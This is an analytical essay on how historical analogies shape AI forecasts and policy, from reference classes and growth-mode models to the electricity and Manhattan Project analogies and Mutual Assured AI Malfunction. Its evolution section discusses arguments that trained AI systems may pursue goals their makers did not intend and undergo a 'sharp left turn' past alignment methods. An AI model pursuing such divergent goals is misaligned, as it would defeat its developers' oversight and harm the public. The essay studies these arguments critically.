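# Historical analogies for transformative AI and what they imply for risk and policy

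## How a past case becomes a forecast or a policy

A historical analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) compares AI with a past technology or event to predict what AI will do or recommend what people should do about it. The most common cases are the evolution of human intelligence, the industrial revolution, electricity, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms). They suggest quite different futures. People who start from electricity tend to expect AI to spread gradually through the economy over decades, while those who start from nuclear weapons tend to expect an arms race.

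Much of the argument concerns transformative AI, which means AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition refers only to effects, so it leaves open how the system works and whether it thinks. It also contains a historical analogy, because the standard of comparison is two past events.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a planned dam will go over budget. The engineer could look up 100 earlier dams of similar size and find that 70 of them did. Those 100 dams are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their outcomes inform a forecast. The share with a given outcome, here 70%, is the base rate, and forecasting from such cases is called the outside view. The engineer could instead take the inside view and reason from the details of this particular dam, such as the rock under it, the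 contractor's staffing and the price of concrete. For AI, inside-view forecasts use things like trends in computing power and how much AI systems speed up AI research.

Dams are easy to forecast from past cases because there are many of them and they are a lot alike, but nobody has a list of 100 transformative technologies.

### Different uses need different similarities

People use a past case in at least three ways, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

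A forecaster who wants a base rate needs many cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out. No single case has to resemble AI closely, but the class as a whole must be alike in whatever drives the outcome.

A past case can also serve as evidence about a causal mechanism, and then one good case may be enough. Economists make this sort of argument when they point out that factories took decades to profit from electric motors because owners had to reorganise the work around them. The argument applies to AI if firms also have to reorganise before they profit from it, even though AI and motors differ in almost every other respect. If a step in the mechanism is missing, a long list of other resemblances doesn't help.

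A past case can also serve as a model for an institution or a law, as in proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For this use, the two cases must be similar in what the institution acts on, including whether inspectors can find and count it and whether states have a reason to let them in. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The nuclear case could therefore be a poor guide to policing AI even if it is a decent guide to how bad the worst outcomes are.

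### The reference class problem

AI belongs to many classes at once. It is a dual-use technology, a general-purpose technology (one used across most of the economy and improving over decades), a kind of software, and perhaps a new kind of intelligent agent. Each class has its own historical record, so the choice of class often determines the forecast. This is known as the reference class problem. Narrowing the class doesn't solve it, because the remaining cases are more like AI but there are fewer of them. Eventually the class has only one member and gives no meaningful base rate.

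Makrehchi places AI in three classes at once. As a nuclear-like risk, AI calls for audits, incident reporting, tracking of computing power and export controls. As a second industrial revolution, it calls for retraining, wage insurance, competition policy and open standards. As the next step after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, it can be expected to bring concentration among producers, wide access for users and more loss of privacy. The policies from different classes can conflict. For example, Makrehchi's industrial list includes making computing power a public infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with controls on who may have it. A forecaster who needs a single probability also has to decide how much weight to give each class.

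The same paper also shows how the choice of cases can determine the conclusion. Makrehchi lists seven large upheavals (writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet) and observes that none was a true "singularity", a break after which existing laws and institutions stop working. Societies eventually absorbed all seven shocks. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome and gives $(0+1)/(7+2)$, or about 11%, as the chance that the next upheaval is a true break. Even if the real rate were 35%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no such break in seven upheavals. The list is therefore compatible with quite a high risk, and Makrehchi does allow for extreme outcomes in AI's case.

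The coding of the cases is also open to dispute. Makrehchi counts the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, as a shock that states and markets absorbed. European states absorbed it, but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive it.

One solution is to use the inside view to choose among the reference classes. Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still on a familiar path, including whether simple scaling trends continue to predict performance, whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, and whether labour markets and law adapt within years or break down within months. This approach seems right to methodical forecasters, but it means the forecast no longer rests on the outside view alone.

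### A dispute about the shape of history

Fisher and Severini (2025), both at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreement over whether AI will transform society is largely disagreement about the history of technology. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think radical change is inevitable, and weak ones think it likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but they project different growth curves. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts. The camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what time span predictions make sense, and whether technology will grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate.

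Their best example is the long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil grants that each single technology follows an S-curve, with fast growth and then a plateau, but holds that successive technologies stack into an exponential with no end in sight. Modis holds that everything under competition meets a limit, so the whole stack is an S-curve as well. The mathematics explains why data did not settle this. An S-curve has the form

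$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the growth rate and $t_0$ the midpoint. While $x$ is far below $K$, the curve is almost exactly $Ke^{r(t-t_0)}$, a plain exponential. Early data fit both stories and carry almost no information about where the ceiling is.

Forecasts that growth would level off and forecasts that it would keep accelerating have both been wrong. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off near 72%, though Modis called that number notional. Fisher and Severini put current use in the United States at about 92% and rising. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

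Fisher and Severini argue that surveys of experts have the same problem, because the experts may already hold one of these views of history. They note that about 68% of respondents to the polls behind Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* came from conferences that the pollsters ran.

Fisher and Severini go too far when they conclude that the debate depends on questions that "may never be fully answerable". Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so their first question, about genuine intelligence, is mostly irrelevant to the forecast. There is also data on the question about growth. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means that research effort has to double in that time (about 5.5% more each year) just to keep progress constant. Whether AI can supply that effort depends on what AI systems can do. That question is answerable,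 though not from history alone.

They are more persuasive about the effects of belief. People who think advanced AI is inevitable have a strong reason to try to build it first, and if enough powerful competitors think so, they may make it true. A view of history used to predict AI's development can therefore also affect that development.

### Maas on metaphors and policy

In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, identifies five stages in a technology's life, from the laboratory to the courts, at which analogies have this kind of influence. Maas treats metaphor and analogy as roughly interchangeable.

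Comparisons can influence technology policy at several stages, starting with innovation. In the 1950s Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet science came to treat computers as tools to think with, while the United States later spent $1 billion on a programme to build machines that think. Comparisons also influence the study of a technology's impacts. Comparing software code with legal text, for instance, helped to bring lawyers into the study of code. Comparisons and framings then affect which issues reach the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines made progress by stressing the injuries these weapons cause, but had less success with the same approach to "killer robots". During policymaking, comparisons influence which problems and remedies officials consider, as when early debates about nanotechnology borrowed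 from asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Finally, comparisons can affect legislation and court judgments. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Critics of that description instead compared the systems to an "art inspector" that takes measurements, which would make a finding of infringement much less likely.

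Maas then catalogues 55 frames for AI under five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, and what unintended effects it has. The frames range from "brain" and "stochastic parrot" to "slave", "judge" and "societal pollutant". Only a few are historical analogies in the sense used here. One of those, "revolutionary technology", is another name for transformative AI, since it refers to a potential impact comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The exact number of frames shouldn't be taken too seriously. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, complains that researchers tend to invent a new typology for each study, and arrives at 49 frames using a different method, based on a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies.

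Two entries in Maas's catalogue show how a comparison directs policymakers' attention. Treating AI as a critical strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, emphasises geopolitical impacts, development races between states, and global proliferation. Treating it as a generally enabling technology, "the new electricity", emphasises ubiquity, use across sectors, increasing returns to scale, the value of capital relative to labour, and inequality. The two lists have no item in common. The comparisons could both be accurate, but a minister who heard only one would consult different people from a minister who heard only the other. Neither list includes an AI system pursuing something its makers did not intend, which Maas puts under a separate frame, AI as a driver of catastrophic risk.

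Maas names three risks of using analogies without reflection. Choosing one analogy hides the fact that others were available, each with its own implications for regulation. An analogy can mislead by missing a key trait of the technology or attributing traits it doesn't have. It can also stop people from understanding the technology on its own terms. The damage lasts longer once legislators write a poor description into law. For example, the Outer Space Treaty barred nuclear weapons from orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could position them in space without technically putting them in orbit. Maas proposes examining any analogy by asking which features it highlights, which it hides, and what the alternatives were.

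### Does a comparison change people's minds?

All this assumes that comparisons affect opinion. The best-known evidence, which Maas cites, comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which 485 students read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics. Among those who read "beast", 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read "virus". Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

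A second experiment changed just one noun and still found a gap, 71% to 54%. But the gap disappeared when participants only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. When people were asked to choose what to investigate further, the metaphor affected their choices if it appeared in the report's opening sentence, but not if it appeared in the closing one. The researchers infer that a metaphor works by organising what the reader takes in afterwards. Their follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

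Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the result. They added a neutral version ("crime is a problem") and ran four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people. In that experiment, the average scores on a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement) were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinion before and after, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whatever the wording.

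Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one answer option, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had earlier rated it at 59, but a 2014 sample rated it at 37. After moving that option to the reform side, they found the effect in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, and again in two new experiments with 526 and 521 people. Recoding another team's null result until it becomes positive is a reason for caution, though one of the new experiments left out the disputed option altogether. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and found the effect on a one-tailed test (p = 0.034), but it was no longer significant when they counted mixed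 answers as the original study had. My best guess is that the effect is small and depends on how the answers are coded.

Newer evidence on AI comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read several pages about AI. Some texts used human-like wording, such as "how they think", and others described the same systems in mechanical terms. On 12 of 13 measures of opinion, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings. A separate group of 97 read articles about AI's dangers, including a warning that its capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether AI will replace human workers barely changed.

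Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than wording. A historical analogy involves both, since a phrase like "the new electricity" also calls a story to mind. Their experiment can't separate the two because the nuclear comparison appeared alongside pages of argument. Giving readers the same argument with and without the comparison would help separate them.

Surveys can't establish the direction of causation either. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected 11,790 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. The metaphors became warmer and more human-like over that period, and the metaphors people used predicted their trust in AI and willingness to use it. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors.

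### Scoring an analogy

Maas writes that, in some sense, an analogy "cannot be 'wrong,' only more tenuous and more or less suitable" for a given purpose. This is reasonable for framing. Nobody can refute the statement that AI is like electricity, because everything is like everything else in some respect. But his claim fits less well with his own warning that analogies can attribute traits to a technology that it doesn't have, since an analogy that does this seems to be wrong.

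Once someone uses a reference class to derive a forecast with a number and a date, events can contradict it, as they did Modis's 72%. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A single bad score proves little, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so the forecasting method should be scored over many forecasts.

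In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether analogies improve forecasts by asking experts to predict the decisions that parties made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed as many analogous cases as they could, rated how similar each was to the target, and matched each case's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from their answers, so the experts could not adjust the final result. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts who worked together were no more accurate than those who worked alone.

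Analogies can improve a forecast, at least when forecasters use them in a structured way, though more than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong. The 60% figure should be read with caution, because experts with several analogies and first-hand experience may simply have known more about conflicts. Transformative AI is also harder to forecast than a dispute with a short list of possible endings. First-hand experience, which went with the best results, is available for only some of the past cases. Some people who negotiated arms-control treaties or sat on the first recombinant DNA committees are still alive, but nobody alive today lived through the industrial revolution.

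## Human evolution, the industrial revolution and electricity

Human evolution, the industrial revolution and the electrification of factories suggest very different speeds for AI-driven change. People who reason from evolution often expect a sudden jump in ability once AI systems pass some threshold. Some economists infer from the long record of economic growth that world output could start doubling every few years, or even every few weeks. But factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, which suggests a much slower change.

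### The small step from ape to human

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains but have much the same gross anatomy, and the difference evolved in only a few hundred thousand generations. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites this as evidence that AI could improve very suddenly.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from how bad natural selection is at design. In a population of 500,000, a gene that raises fitness by 3% needs about 875 generations to spread. Even so, the fossil record shows no sign that each improvement in the brains of human ancestors took longer than the one before. By his rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and that from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. Intelligence therefore doesn't seem to get much harder to improve as it approaches the human level. The selection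 pressure on brains was also external and fairly steady, whereas an AI system that redesigned itself would get better at redesigning as it went. Yudkowsky concludes that such a system would either get stuck or improve explosively, with little room in between.

The argument is weakest in assuming that selection on brains was steady. Yudkowsky concedes that it almost certainly intensified once our ancestors began to compete by thinking. In that case, a lot of optimisation went into the last step, and the gap between chimpanzees and humans is less surprising. He answers that mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread, so the return on each improvement can't have fallen very far. But this only limits how far the return in offspring could have fallen, and he grants that sexual selection may have disproportionately rewarded being slightly cleverer.

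Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took this further in a 2018 blog post with what people now call the changing selection pressures argument. He argued that the ancestors of chimpanzees gained little from being able to do science or build on each other's knowledge, so evolution didn't make even the easy improvements in those abilities. When those abilities became useful, selection made the easy improvements quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should make the easy improvements as they go, and AI progress should be much smoother than human evolution was.

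In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo, who gave the argument its name, separates the claim that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along from the claim that AI developers will continually optimise for whatever makes their systems more capable. The second claim is only partly true, because developers can only optimise what they can measure. They first train language models to predict text, for example, and abilities such as translation have come as by-products. Still, ability has so far risen over a long series of model releases, which fits Christiano's picture better than one of a single leap. Yudkowsky's prediction is about systems that improve themselves without outside help, so the record doesn't refute it.

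### Evolution and what AI systems will want

The other argument from evolution is about goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat natural selection as a training process with one criterion, passing on genes. Humans ended up wanting things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sweet food and sex, rather than wanting to pass on as many genes as possible. Once they had the technology, they satisfied those wants with sucralose, which has no calories, and sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. A system that behaves well in training may want something that only coincided with good behaviour there, and a much more capable system could pursue it in ways its makers would hate.

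Some critics object that natural selection has no purposes, so humans can't have failed to follow them. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because it only requires that the resulting motives don't match the criterion for selection.

Quintin Pope raises a more serious objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). Evolution selects genomes, and each genome sets up a brain that learns through billions of small steps over a lifetime and then dies. Pope points out that developers train AI differently. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts the network itself after each batch of examples and keeps the result.

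The "sharp left turn" of the title is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outrun the methods that kept it aligned. In Pope's account, human ability took off because culture let each generation keep what the previous one had learned. AI training already retains what is learned, so AI will not get a comparable jump in ability. Developers can also shape an AI's goals by training directly against behaviour they dislike, whereas evolution could not correct a preference for sucralose in an individual brain.

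Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that this standard would rule out most arguments from a reference class, since the mechanism behind a past case rarely applies directly to AI. A commenter defending Pope answered that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes, and that we then can't learn anything about one from the other. That seems right when people use evolution as evidence about a mechanism, as they mostly do.

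Two other replies to Pope are better. First, many animals already pass information to their young outside the genes, through teaching, hormones and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. If these channels are common, it is odd that large gains from culture went unrealized until humans evolved. Second, AI systems have become a little more like the two-level case. Models now reason at length before they answer, and agents work for hours from their own notes, so some of what they do depends on a process that training shapes only indirectly.

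Evolution shows that an optimiser can produce a capable agent whose goals differ from what it was optimised for. But it is one case, so it can't show how often this happens, and Pope's objection removes much of the reason for treating this outcome as the default. Experiments on AI models are better evidence because researchers can repeat them and vary the training.

### The industrial revolution and growth modes

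An economy that grows at a rate $g$ per year doubles in $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years. Doubling takes about 23 years at 3%, roughly the recent rate for the world, and about 2.6 years at 30%. After a decade, an economy growing at 3% is about a third larger, while one growing at 30% is almost 14 times its original size.

Economic growth of 30% a year sounds absurd today, as 3% would have to a medieval farmer. The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. His *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) gives the following estimates.

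| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | unclear | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If another transition sped up growth by a similar factor of 60 to 250, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's article gives a faster range of a week to a month, apparently based on his earlier estimate that the industrial mode, once fully established, would double output about every six years. Hanson suggests that machines able to do most human mental work could cause such a speed-up, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries and improving a single small industry could not have such a large effect.

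Two transitions are a tiny sample, and the forecast for the next one depends on how one models them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two models to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson's preferred model treats the industrial revolution as one long transition. The other adds up four exponentials and splits the industrial revolution into two steps, first to a doubling time of 58 years and then to 15. The models fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but the preferred model gives a next doubling time of one to two and a half weeks, while the other gives anything from 18 days to four years.

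Hanson also checked what each model would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth, but the preferred model predicted only 22-fold. The abstract of a later version of the paper concludes only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

The early data are also very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traces one widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series draws on the same family of estimates. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but finds that a one-off change explains the evidence at least as well as a long accelerating trend.

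Other researchers drop the separate eras and fit one smooth curve in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger:

$$\frac{\dot y}{y} = s\,y^{B}$$

Here $y$ is output, $\dot y$ is its rate of change, and $s$ and $B$ are constants. Growth is exponential if $B$ is zero, and output reaches infinity on a finite date if $B$ is positive. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and predicted that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without the predicted explosion. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks, estimated $B$ at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, and got a median explosion date of 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last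 two centuries suggest. In a reply to Garfinkel, he accepts that growth may well have accelerated in separate episodes and that all of them may be in the past.

The growth argument is stronger when it relies on a mechanism. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes a loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth rose from 0.03% a year around 5000 BC to 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, richer families had fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies settled at around 2% a year per person. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, extra output could again add workers, and growth could start accelerating again.

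This explains both the old acceleration and the modern steadiness better than a straight extrapolation or Hanson's eras do. It also makes the dispute depend on how completely AI can replace human labour, since a few tasks that only people can do might hold everything else back. Davidson calls growth above 30% by 2100 plausible but far from certain. The experts in the best survey he found were far more sceptical, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average under 5% a year. However, the survey gave them no information about advanced AI.

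### Why factories took forty years to profit from electricity

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explains the delay.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who electrified early mostly replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new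 factories when the old ones still worked, and engineers and managers had to learn how to design around the motor. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the new motors.

David was writing about computers, which had done little for measured productivity by 1990. The comparison held up fairly well. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade.

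In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar lessons to AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply a minor effect. They distinguish between inventing new methods, such as large language models, developing products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so progress can be rapid in the laboratory and slow outside it. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

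Narayanan and Kapoor base their policies on this slow pace, which would give societies time to respond as changes happen. Their main approach to catastrophic risk is therefore resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, rather than nonproliferation. For example, better defences against hacking help regardless of who the attacker is or which model they used. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a high priority. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

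Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people have already taken up AI unusually fast. A worker can open a chatbot without waiting for the employer to rebuild anything. Sales figures support their claim. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the 2026 data then available. But revenue shows only that customers are buying AI, and early factory owners also bought electric motors before they rebuilt their factories to make good use of them.

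Another objection is that speeding up progress depends most on AI researchers adopting AI. They work at the companies that build it, can use new models before anyone else, and have strong reasons to reorganise their work around AI.

### Software and AI research in 2026

Software is a good place to test the electricity analogy because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50% more projects, and put out 30% more releases. Across four app stores,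 the number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

The likely cause is that people still have to review the code and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that code $X$ and human review $H$ count equally in producing finished software $Y$:

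$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent $-3$ corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. With $X$ and $H$ both at 1, $Y$ is 1. If code becomes unlimited and review stays at 1, $Y$ rises only to $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26.

This looks a lot like a factory with a new electric motor and its old shafts, but it doesn't show that the delay will last for decades. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for the full set of tools, so the bottleneck has loosened somewhat in about four years. Better models may produce work that needs less review, or may do the reviewing themselves. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it can't show whether the new apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

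Evidence from inside an AI company points to faster change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

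The size of the effect is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI has always done best.

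Even so, this weakens the argument from electricity that everything about AI will be slow. Hospitals and banks may take decades to reorganise around AI while a few companies set the pace at which the models improve. Resilience would still be worth having, but defences that institutions build over decades may face capabilities that arrive within a year or two. The finding also fits one link in Davidson's loop, from more capable AI to faster research, but it isn't evidence about whether world output will follow.

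The largest remaining disagreement is over whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. But a single estimated doubling is compatible with both compounding growth and a one-time gain from better tools. Repeating METR's measurement in 2027 would help distinguish between these explanations more than any further study of the industrial revolution or human evolution.

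## Nuclear weapons

People use analogies to evolution, the industrial revolution and electricity mainly to predict how fast AI will change the world. They use the analogy to nuclear weapons more to work out what governments should do, and they disagree. Some conclude that the United States should race to build the most powerful AI first, others that rival states should threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and others that an international agency should control the technology.

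### A second Manhattan Project

The usual model for a race to build advanced AI is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at all mental work. In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said at Oak Ridge, where wartime plants enriched uranium for the bomb, that the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2" and that it was critical for the United States to win this race, as it had won the first (WPLN, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). That November, an executive order in the Federal Register (2025)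 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science, as an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The commission's plan resembles the Manhattan Project less than its name suggests. The commission asks for a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before others, and for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. These companies also sell to the public, whereas the Army ran the Manhattan Project and the government owned the result. AGI also lacks a clear finishing line like the bomb's test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and the commission's definition conflates matching people with surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task".

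Researchers are more cautious about the term "arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that scholars mostly avoid applying the term to the whole competition over AI, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. A race for a general technology can still be dangerous. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a race for a patent. In the model, the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

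### How long a lead lasts

The United States won the first nuclear race, and its monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Some American policymakers had expected to keep that monopoly indefinitely, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024).

Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. In a 2022 study that Hatz summarises, the philosopher Toby Ord uses this example to criticise plans that put off most AI safety work until just before someone builds very powerful AI. Such plans assume that the leading project will be far enough ahead to stop and make its system safe. Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, key ideas would leak at a similar rate, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have very little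 time for safety work.

The argument may be stronger for AI than for the bomb. Soviet physicists had a stolen design but still needed years to build the plants to make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. But stolen weights don't enable the thief to train the next model, so a leader with more chips and better researchers could pull ahead again.

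Secrecy had also done little to prevent the bomb. The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and after the discovery of fission he urged colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany. A French team published anyway in 1939. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, found in a 2015 study that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, Hatz reports. Grace thinks they probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might apply their work. Szilárd also helped to write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939. The letter is hard to count as a success or a failure, because it was meant to keep Germany from getting the bomb first but also helped to start the American programme.

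### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject an AI Manhattan Project and take their model from the later Cold War. They argue that rivals would not sit and watch while the United States built superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither superpower attacked because the other could still have destroyed it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The reasoning has five steps:

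1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. They therefore have a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeds, especially if it begins an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.
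4. They also have the means. Security at most AI companies is lax, the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile, and the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily.
5. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance in the first place.

The threats would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres. States would discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response, and would eventually let each other verify what their data centres were doing.

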